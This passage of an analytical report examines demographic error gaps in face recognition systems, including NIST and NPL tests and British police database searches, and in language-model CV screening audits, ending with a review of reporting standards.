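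In tests on pairs of photographs, NIST set the threshold to allow one false match in 10,000 for white men. More than half of the 17 algorithms then produced at most three false matches in 10,000 for black men, Asian men and white women. That comparison did not include black women. A buyer who chose well in 2020 could therefore have narrowed the gap from ten or a hundred times to about three times for several groups.

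The Security Industry Association (2020) offered a weaker defence, that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. Staying below 1% shows very little, because at that rate, comparing a face with 10,000 strangers would produce about 100 false matches.

### Accuracy has improved faster than equality

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019. According to the Federation of American Scientists, error rates in NIST's tests fell to a third of their 2020 level by 2025 for pairs of photographs, and to a fifth for mugshot searches. In June 2026, Grother illustrated the longer trend with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match.

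These gains are reductions in missed matches. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to allow a fixed overall rate of false matches, then counts the true matches the algorithm misses. A developer can therefore rise in the rankings by missing fewer people, without making false matches any more even across demographic groups.

NIST also publishes a table of false match rates by group, which it last updated in March 2025. It divides people by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, which makes 50 groups, and compares photographs only of people from the same group. The federation averaged the results of the ten best performers:

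| Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women and men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20–35 | 2.9 |

The gap between the most extreme groups was much larger. The top performer falsely matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65 and about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a ratio of 358. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares the worst of many groups with the best, and the federation warns that the estimates for narrow groups are noisy. The ratio of 23 is a better guide because it covers people of all ages and both sexes from each region.

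Differences between countries in cameras, lighting and the number of photographs filed under the wrong name may inflate even that ratio. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company, told the federation that his company sees racial differences of about 1.5 times in practice. If he is right, NIST's test greatly exaggerates the gap that customers would see. But he has a commercial interest and the federation cites no published data for his figure, so it justifies an independent test on other photographs and can't replace one.

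Among the 12 companies behind the 20 best algorithms, the federation also followed the eight that had submitted at least four versions. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced all three ratios in the table as their software developed. SenseTime's ratios grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. The three successes suggest that a company can make its newer software fairer, but this does not happen automatically. Klare said that NIST's tests had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups.

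In his June 2026 presentation, Grother reported that false match rates still varied by group for most algorithms submitted to NIST. One of his examples, a March 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

Accuracy has improved a great deal, as critics say, but the gaps in false matches have not disappeared. How much the remaining gaps matter depends partly on the pictures. The federation gives the example of an algorithm that missed one true match in 500 with mugshots but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk pictures with visa photographs. It suspects that a large ratio between groups' error rates in good conditions may persist in bad ones, where more frequent errors would make the absolute gap large too. Nobody has a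 big enough collection of surveillance pictures, labelled by group, to settle this.

Improved algorithms also help only the customers who upgrade to them. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and advises buyers to replace them regularly.

### The companies in *Gender Shades*

Gender classification improved much faster, at least at the companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits of members of parliament, adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* the next year.

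| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

After August 2018, quoting IBM's 34.7% as current overstated the actual figure by a factor of two, and quoting Microsoft's 20.8% overstated it by a factor of almost 14. The federation says Microsoft improved by balancing its training data, which supports Baker's view that developers can fix such gaps quickly.

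But the two companies that nobody had named still had gaps about as large as those in the first audit. This fits the argument that publicity gets software fixed, and it counts against the idea that ordinary progress would have closed the gaps by itself. The comparison can't prove that publicity caused the fixes, because it covers only five companies and they differed in many other ways.

The second audit also reused the photographs from the first, so a company that expected this could have tuned its program to them. NIST keeps its test photographs private, which makes such tuning much harder.

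Buyers would now learn less from repeating the audit again, because the 2017 error rates are for products that IBM and Microsoft no longer offer. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face software in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its features for estimating gender and age.

### Britain's tests of Idemia and Corsight

NIST tests algorithms at thresholds it chooses. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national centre for measurement, tests products for the police over a range of thresholds, including ones the police might use. The Home Office and police bodies commissioned NPL's two most recent studies of newer software. Both studies used the same 401 people, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022. Most were actors and extras, and the rest were teenage police cadets.

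NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, tested the software chosen for a new national face-matching service. NPL used pictures of volunteers to search a database of about 180,000 police photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't.

At any threshold between 3052 and 3981, on Idemia's own scale, the software made no errors of either kind. Outside that range the groups differed:

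| | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly matched, threshold 2010 | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Either error, thresholds 3052 to 3981 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Missed, threshold 7727 | 9.8% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

The differences by race and sex in the first row were not statistically significant, but the difference between black women and black men in the last row was.

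This is the best evidence for the critics' claim that good software can eliminate the gaps. But the volunteers posed for clear photographs, with about 200 pixels between their eyes, and the police will also search with pictures from security cameras and doorbells. NPL says the threshold may need adjusting for images of different quality. It also identified the error-free range from the results of this same test, so a new group of people might produce errors inside it.

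A perfect score from a small group also leaves some doubt. The test included 60 black women. If the software made errors on 5% of black women, the chance of it making none on these 60 would be about 4.6% (0.95 to the 60th power). The test therefore makes an error rate above 5% unlikely but can't rule out 1% or 2%. Repeating the searches with more pictures of the same women doesn't help much.

Some summaries soon dropped the condition about thresholds. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) kept it, saying that at some settings the software shows no significant variation between groups. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance* reported that NPL had found no differences in performance between groups, and gave no threshold in that passage. Biometric Update had rightly criticised others for confusing two kinds of face software. Omitting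 the threshold from a favourable result is the same sort of mistake that critics accuse the ACLU's supporters of making with unfavourable ones.

The second product came from Corsight, whose chief privacy officer had called a story about a wrongful arrest clickbait. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that checks passers-by against a watchlist and alerts the police to a match. During five police operations in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, the volunteers had each walked past the cameras about ten times. NPL ran the recordings through Corsight's software with a watchlist of 180,000 faces:

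| Threshold | False alerts | People affected | Rate, black | Rate, Asian | Rate, white | People on the watchlist recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% | 94% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% | 92% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% | 89% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

At a threshold of 40, the false alert rate was 7.0% for black people, about 23 times the 0.3% rate for white people. For black women it was 10.2%. A higher threshold reduced false alerts for everybody, but the system then recognised fewer of the people the police were looking for.

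Police have used a threshold of 55 in some operations. NPL calls the software equitable at that setting because the differences were not statistically significant, but that conclusion is too strong. Only three people set off false alerts at 55, which NPL itself says is too few to reveal a difference between groups. Under its criteria, a product can pass because the test was too small to detect a gap. NPL's rates suggest that one black woman caused five of the seven false alerts, so the test provides little evidence about black women in general at this threshold. Some gap probably remains at 55, given the large gaps at lower thresholds.

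The errors would still be rare in use. Police watchlists have been much smaller than 180,000, and NPL expects false alerts to fall in proportion to the size of the list. With 18,000 faces and a threshold of 55, it predicts one false alert for every 5,700 passers-by not on the list. At a threshold of 50, the overall rate would be one in 1,900, but for black women it would be about one in 375. Police guidance suggests a limit of one in 1,000 for most operations, so NPL judged the software not equitable at that setting. With a watchlist of 1,800, the predicted rate for black women falls to about one in 3,700, and the software passes.

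At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 94% of black men on the watchlist and 86% of white men, a difference that could be due to chance. The recognition rate varied slightly more between operations, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, and that variation was statistically significant.

The two products did different jobs, so these results don't establish that Idemia's is better, but they show that a buyer can't judge the size of a product's gap from its name and date alone. The threshold can matter more than either. Newer products also protect people only once they replace older ones, and NPL (2025) noted that the Police National Database was still using software from another company, Cognitec.

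### Job applicants who differ only in name

There is no long series of tests like NIST's for language models that screen job applicants. Researchers usually change only the name on a CV and compare the model's answers. This measures unequal treatment rather than a performance gap in the strict sense, because nobody knows which applicants would have done the job well. The debate has still followed the same course, except that many of the newer results reverse the old gap instead of only shrinking it.

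Bloomberg published one of the best-known tests in March 2024. Its reporters asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was more than a year old, to rank eight equally qualified CVs with names typical of black, white, Hispanic and Asian men and women. They repeated this 1,000 times for each job. If names made no difference, each group would come top 12.5% of the time. For a job as a financial analyst, black men came top about 8% of the time and Asian women about 17%.

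This became a story about racism against black applicants, and the figures for that job support it. The figures don't show a general preference for white men, since Asian women did best. For jobs in human resources and retail, the model seldom put any man first.

Later in 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington published *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three models that produce embeddings of whole documents and don't write answers. The models compared more than 500 CVs with more than 500 job descriptions and picked out the CVs most similar to each description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in 11%, and they never favoured black men over white men.

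The 85% figure is the share of tests in which white names had a statistically significant advantage. It doesn't measure the size of that advantage, and a small but consistent preference would produce the same figure as a large one.

Johann Gaebler, Sharad Goel and colleagues were already reporting the opposite in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). They asked several chat models to assess real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district, and found moderate differences that mostly favoured women and members of racial minorities. The pattern hardly changed when they varied the instructions or the documents they gave the models.

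In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. Women scored higher than men with similar experience and education, but black men scored lower, so campaigners against racism and campaigners against discrimination towards men could both cite the study accurately. The researchers estimated that the differences in scores could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

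In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several that anyone can download, screen job candidates. With simple prompts, telling the models not to discriminate seemed to prevent bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the rates at which the models recommended an interview differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

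The two audits from 2026 described earlier, by Morla and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran, found less.

| Study | Task | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 2024 | Rank eight CVs | Varied by job; black men did worst for financial analyst |
| Wilson and Caliskan, 2024 | Match CVs to job descriptions | White and male names |
| Gaebler and colleagues, 2024 | Assess real teaching applications | Women and minorities, moderately |
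| An and colleagues, 2025 | Score CVs one at a time | Women; against black men |
| Karvonen and Marks, 2025 | Recommend interviews, with details of the employer | Black and female candidates |
| Morla and colleagues, 2026 | Score profiles under six names | Against white men, slightly |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026 | Rate and rank applicants | No significant difference |

### Why the results conflict

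The type of software tested probably explains part of the conflict. An embedding model measures how similar two texts are, so it can pick up associations between names and jobs from its training text. Wilson and Caliskan found that even how often a name appeared in such text affected the results. Companies train chat models further by rewarding answers that people approve of, which discourages open prejudice. This training may also bias a model in the opposite direction. None of these studies isolated the effect of that training, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

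The task also matters, because ranking can magnify a tiny preference. Suppose two candidates are equally good, but a model adds a hundredth of a point to one's score because of her name. A researcher who compares the scores will find a trivial gap, but if the researcher asks for a ranking and the model follows its scores exactly, she will come first every time. The preference would hardly affect an employer who interviews everyone above a generous cut-off, but an employer who interviews only one candidate would always choose her.

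The surrounding text can also bring out a preference that a simpler test misses. A model may treat a short prompt about fairness as a test of fairness, while a page about a company's values contains many cues that could shift its answer in either direction. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias to a low level by removing the models' internal signals for race and sex, which suggests that the models were responding to the names, not just to accidental differences in wording.

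Newer models are therefore only one reason why the results changed. The 2025 studies also used different prompts, tasks and CVs, so the table doesn't show that bias against black applicants gradually turned into bias against white ones. To show that, researchers would have to run the same test on successive versions of one model, as NIST does with face recognition. Companies also replace chat models so quickly that most of these results describe software few employers would choose today.

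People on opposite sides of politics have publicised the results that suit them. Those who want stricter rules for hiring software cite the 85% figure, and those who think AI companies have overcorrected cite the preference for black and female candidates. Each side can accuse the other, with some justification, of selecting findings to provoke anger. But the studies are mostly careful, and they don't contradict one another, because they tested different software doing different things. None of them shows that "AI" in general discriminates against black people or against white men. An employer who wants to know what its own system does will have to swap the names on its own applications and test them with the model and prompt it uses.

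## Whether a gap does harm in use: the British police database

Tests on volunteers' photographs can't show whether a performance gap hurts anyone, because that depends on how the police set the software and what officers do with its results. Britain is one of the few countries with public evidence on both, as well as a laboratory test of the software.

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. This is called retrospective facial recognition because it uses existing pictures rather than live cameras. Software from the company Cognitec returns a list of similar faces. According to the Home Office, a trained operator then examines them, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and the police must look for other evidence before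 they act.

The police use these searches far more than they used to. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that searches of the database rose from 3,360 in 2014 to 85,000 in 2022, the year after an upgrade to the algorithm. Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, according to inspectors' figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

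### The laboratory's results

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software that used the same 401 volunteers and the same numbers of searches as the Idemia test, 3,513 for people in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. The database held about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, black and white women and men.

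With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it worked almost perfectly for every group. But searches with no threshold also return wrong faces for everyone who isn't in the database. The table shows, at five thresholds, how often the software returned a wrong face (a false positive) for people who weren't in the database, and how often it found people who were:

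| Threshold | Wrong face, white | Wrong face, Asian | Wrong face, black | Wrong face, black women | Right person found, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.8% |

The gap at 0.8 is very unlikely to be due to chance. NPL calculated that chance alone would produce such a large difference between white volunteers and the others less than once in 1,000 tests. The 9.9% figure comes from only 60 black women and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white volunteers.

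The ratio is much less certain. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for black volunteers was nearly 140 times the rate for white volunteers, but the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 points. A standard error as large as the rate suggests that one person accounts for all the errors. Since the software made no errors on white men at this threshold, that person would be one of the 82 white women. If a second white woman had caused as many errors, the ratio would have halved.

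The ratio also changes with the threshold. The false positive rate for black women was about 100 times the rate for white women at a threshold of 0.8, but only about five times at 0.7 (71.6% for black women and 14.9% for white women). Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 also widened the absolute gap from about 10 percentage points to about 57. A reporter who wanted the most dramatic ratio would choose 0.8, although many more black women would be wrongly matched at 0.7.

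The false positive rate also varied by sex and age. At 0.8 it was 0.4% for black men, so nearly all the false positives for black volunteers involved women. Among Asian volunteers, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though that difference could be due to chance. The rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

At a threshold of 0.9, nobody had a false positive, but the software missed more of the people who were in the database. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of black volunteers. It did worst on black men, finding 83.0%. A miss can leave a crime unsolved, which harms the victim.

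On these clear photographs, a setting of 0.85 would have been a good compromise. At that setting, the software found 96.8% of black volunteers and 96.9% of white ones, and NPL judged the differences in false positives too small to be statistically significant. Compared with 0.8, it would have lost fewer than two correct matches in every hundred.

### Who ends up on the list

A false positive in one of these searches harms someone in the database, not the unidentified person in the suspect's picture. The person in the database may become a suspect because the two look alike. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person the police are looking for, but some don't.

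This risk falls on people whose custody photographs the police have kept, many of whom have no conviction. A judge ruled in 2012 that the police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge. Computer Weekly reports two estimates of the number of unlawfully held pictures in the database, "hundreds of thousands" and "probably several million". Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, also found that the database included many people who had never been charged. If the police arrest one group more often without good reason, they expose more of its members to false matches, however well the software works.

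The choice of whom to search for matters as well. NPL calculated who would appear at the top of the list in searches for people who weren't in the database, at a threshold of 0.7. It did this first for equal numbers of searches for each group, and then for searches in proportion to police arrests:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, equal searches | Share of wrong top candidates, searches in proportion to arrests |
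|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

White men go from the smallest share of wrong candidates to the largest because the police arrest so many of them. NPL concluded that the demographics of the people police search for can affect fairness more than algorithmic bias does. Critics of bias research could fairly cite this result, since a reporter who knew only the error rates would expect most of the wrongly flagged people to be black women.

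The algorithm still matters. When searches were in proportion to arrests, black women made up about 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the wrong candidates. Part of that excess comes from the test database, which held as many photographs of black women as of white men. Even with no threshold, black women were 4% of the wrong top candidates.

The real database is about 100 times larger than the test one and presumably has a different demographic mix. If its photographs matched recent arrests, it would hold about 190,000 pictures of black women, six times as many as the test, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. With more faces to search, the software would produce more false positives for everyone at a given threshold, and the increase would be largest for white men. The ratios between the groups' error rates would therefore probably be smaller than in the laboratory.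 The 9.9% figure is good evidence of a fault in the software, but it is not an estimate of how often real searches for black women go wrong.

### "A limited set of circumstances"

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025 with its own summary. It said that, at the setting the police use, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It didn't name the groups, give their error rates or disclose the setting. The only performance figure it gave in the summary was favourable. The software found the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database.

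The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to say what threshold the police use. In NPL's table, the software found 97.4% of people at 0.85, 99.0% at 0.8 and more at lower thresholds, so the "over 99%" figure fits only a threshold of about 0.8 or below. If this inference is right, the police were using the software in the range where NPL found large gaps. At 0.8, one search in ten for a black woman who wasn't in the test database returned a wrong face, and at 0.7 seven in ten did.

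The Home Office's phrase is defensible in a narrow sense, because a false positive of this kind can occur only when the person isn't in the database, and the gap between groups disappears at a high enough threshold. But the police search because they don't know who the person is, so they can't tell beforehand whether that person is in the database. The summary gave readers little idea of how large the gap was.

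Press reports gave more of the numbers. DIGIT, a technology news site, printed the false positive rates of 4.0%, 5.5% and 0.04% and quoted the official phrase in the next paragraph, so readers could judge the phrase for themselves. Biometric Update, which has often criticised careless stories about bias, ran the headline *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

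The most critical headline was *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, on a joint investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Liberty Investigates belongs to the civil liberties group Liberty, which had supported a successful court challenge to police use of live facial recognition. The headline is accurate if "biased" means having unequal error rates. Wilding and Boffey also report that black women had false positives "almost 100 times more frequently than white women at certain settings". This matches NPL's figures at the 0.8 setting, although the white women's rate apparently depends on one woman.

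The article is misleading where it says that forces complained about a "more accurate version" of the system. They were complaining about a higher threshold on the same software, which produces fewer false positives but more misses. Still, someone who read only the article would have understood the test better than someone who read only the Home Office's summary.

The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), criticised the government for not disclosing the bias sooner. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said the ICO had learned of the bias only the previous week and called the delay disappointing. The statement described the bias as "historical", although the police were still using the algorithm.

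### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered

Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that police chiefs had known of NPL's findings for more than a year, since September 2024. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold, which it said significantly reduced the effect of the bias. The share of searches that produced possible matches then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The following month the council reversed its decision.

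These figures don't show how many useful leads the police lost. If the police pictures had been as clear as the volunteers' photographs, the software would still have found 92% of the people who were in the database, even at 0.9. Missed matches could then explain only a small part of the fall from 56% to 14%. Most of the lost results would have been wrong faces, which the police would have been better off without.

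But police pictures are often much worse than those used in laboratory tests, so a threshold that loses few suspects in a laboratory may lose many in practice. Forces may therefore have been right that raising the threshold hurt investigations. The council could have checked by counting how many leads at the lower threshold proved correct, and how many of those correct leads the higher threshold would have removed. Wilding and Boffey's article doesn't mention any such count.

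Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". That may be partly true of this software when the pictures are poor. A better algorithm would reduce the conflict between usefulness and bias, and the Home Office has bought one. In the meantime, a force could reasonably accept more wrong faces when searching for a murderer than for a shoplifter. The council instead returned to the lower threshold and relied on officers to reject the wrong faces.

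### Whether officers catch the mistakes

Baker proposed that investigators confirm a match by eye before relying on it. British police already had that safeguard, and the Home Office says it has always been in place. NPL tested only the software, so its results don't measure how many false matches reviewers reject.

The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to investigate. The inspectorate had already supported the technology. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that in 2025 the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run one before closing any investigation in which they had a suitable picture.

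The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. The inspectors said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

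These findings count against Baker's remedy as British police have practised it. A second look protects people only if the officer knows the match may be wrong and checks it against other evidence. The phrase "a small number of cases" is also evidence against the view that officers routinely arrest whoever the software suggests. Neither summary of the report gives the number of cases the inspectors examined, so the failure rate is unknown.

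The arrest of Alvi Choudhury shows how the safeguard can fail. Wilding describes how police arrested him at his door in Southampton in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, had been working at the time of the burglary and had never been to the town. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers interviewed him and showed him a picture of the suspect, another South Asian man. When Choudhury asked whether it looked anything like him, the officers laughed at how little it did. The police had his photograph only because they had arrested him by mistake in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the photograph.

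Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, later told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the pictures themselves, but that means the human check took place and failed. The officers who interviewed Choudhury saw the difference at once, so this was not the hard case that the Federation of American Scientists had warned about, in which two faces are difficult to tell apart. A phone call to his employer might also have prevented the arrest.

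Nobody can prove that the performance gap caused this mistake, because the software also returns wrong faces for white men. NPL's results make it more likely that the gap was the cause. At a threshold of 0.7, the false positive rate was 38.6% in searches for Asian men and 8.4% in searches for white men. If the rate for Asian men had also been 8.4%, almost four in five of the false positives in searches for them would not have happened. The proportion could be smaller in the real database, because it probably contains many more white men.

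In another case, South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. The software had ranked him 32nd on a list of possible facial matches, so a person must have chosen him over 31 higher-ranked faces. Changing the algorithm might have taken him off the list, but better checking would have prevented the arrest either way.

### How common the harm is

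There is substantial evidence that the searches help the police. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales study in which facial recognition identified people in minutes, compared with about 14 days by other methods. A later version of the factsheet describes a burglar who admitted to 79 burglaries after a search identified him. It also describes a case in which several men forced their way into a vulnerable woman's home and one assaulted her. A search produced an identification within ten minutes, and police arrested a man within 24 hours. In a letter published by Parliament, *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, a minister credits the searches with 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024.

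The government chose these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often searches succeed. But they show that missed matches also harm people, and advocates of a higher threshold have to take that into account.

The known harm is also rare. According to police chiefs' documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database up to November 2025. They made more than half a million such searches between 2018 and 2024. If forces had reported every wrongful arrest, the rate would probably be below about one in 170,000 searches, and Baker would be right that such arrests almost never happen.

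There are good reasons to doubt that the reporting was reliable. Choudhury learned that facial recognition was involved only after he complained, and someone who doesn't complain may never find out. CaraComp notes that the inspectors found the police don't always record their searches. South Wales Police paid its damages in the same month that the chiefs' documents refer to. The search behind that payment may have used a different database, in which case the documents were correct but covered only part of the problem. Two solicitors told Wilding they are working on other claims of wrongful arrest.

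False matches also harm people whom the police question but don't arrest, and nobody knows how many there are. All the British people who have come forward in these reports belong to ethnic minorities, including Shaun Thompson, a black campaigner whom police stopped after a false match from live cameras. This is what we would expect from the performance gap, but lawyers and journalists may be more likely to take up such cases, so we can't estimate a rate from a handful of them.

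Some evidence suggests that reviewers reject most wrong faces. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that only about 2% of 4,006 Scottish searches in 2023–24 produced a positive match or a lead. In the year to March 2026, 74% of British searches returned at least one possible match. The figures come from different years and forces, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But if Scottish searches also returned faces most of the time, operators must have discarded nearly all of them.

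Even good reviewers can let through many mistakes at this scale. If 74% of 291,341 searches return a face, operators must judge possible matches in about 216,000 searches a year. If they wrongly accepted a face in one of every 1,000 of these, more than 200 innocent people a year would come under investigation. This error rate is hypothetical, because nobody has measured the real one. To measure it, the police would have to record each match an officer accepted, whether it was correct, and the race and sex of the person it pointed to.

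The police may soon face more pressure to keep such records. In August 2026 the data regulator published audits of five forces' use of facial recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

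## Standards for reporting a gap and for dismissing one

Some of the disputes above went on longer because somebody left out a fact that could have settled them, such as the scores behind the ACLU's 28 false matches or the threshold that British police use. Standards bodies and medical researchers have listed what a report on an AI system should contain. They wrote these lists for testers, but people who dismiss a gap can leave out just as much.

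### What existing standards require

For face recognition, the main document is *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. It covers any system that recognises people by their physical traits. Before testing, the tester must write a plan that names the groups, the error rates to compare, the size of gap that would matter and the number of people needed. The tester must also report any differences between the test conditions and those in which customers will use the system.

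Testers should not determine people's race or sex from the same pictures that the software will compare. A lens that distorts a face can change both the label and the software's score, making race and errors look linked when they aren't. Testers must determine a person's sex from a DNA test or by asking the person.

ISO/IEC accepts both absolute and relative gaps, so testers who follow the standard can choose between very different headline numbers. For more than two groups, one of its measures compares the largest error rate with the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. At a threshold of 0.7, the police software's false positive rates ran from 8.4% for white men to 71.6% for black women, and the geometric mean of the six rates was 27.6%. That gives a measure of about 2.6, while the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is 8.5. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for white men was zero,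 so the geometric mean is also zero and the measure can't be calculated.

The ISO/IEC standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and it gives no guidance on finding causes. It excludes software that estimates gender, age or emotion, so it would not apply to *Gender Shades*. The full text costs 135 Swiss francs.

The 2022 guidance that Schwartz and colleagues wrote for NIST is free, voluntary and much broader. They call checking performance by group "a basic consideration". They warn against testing under ideal conditions and against data dredging (p-hacking), and they caution that human overseers rarely live up to expectations without a lot of support. But they leave the choice of fairness measure open, so two testers could follow the guidance and reach opposite verdicts on COMPAS. They leave it open because the choice depends on the context and no system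 can normally satisfy every measure.

*AI in Healthcare*, a summary of a review of 26 medical reporting guidelines, concludes that none is a universal, high-quality standard. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) covers programs that diagnose or predict illness. It asks researchers to report performance with ranges of uncertainty, including for key subgroups, and to give the number of participants in each analysis. Its separate checklist for abstracts asks only for overall performance, so a study can follow both lists and still leave a gap out of the abstract, the only part many readers see. The statement also warns that the checklist doesn't measure quality, since researchers can fully describe a bad test.

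*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is weaker on this point. Researchers have to report details of bias assessments only "if undertaken", so those who never compared groups can still comply. The guideline is stricter about selective reporting, because researchers have to say which thresholds and comparisons they planned and which were exploratory.

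*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) covers studies like the one on race-based medicine. A review of 137 earlier studies had found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the questions or the number of chat sessions. Under the guideline, researchers should report both, along with the exact model, how they developed their prompts, the number of answers and the standard for judging them.

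In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) ask developers to name the groups at risk before testing and to report which groups the data under-represent. They also want warnings about labels that stand in for something else, as spending stood in for illness in the hospital risk score. They intend their 29 recommendations to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist.

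None of these documents is aimed at journalists, so a reporter who covers an algorithm has to adapt them.

### What a fair report needs

The standards and the cases in earlier sections suggest eleven items.

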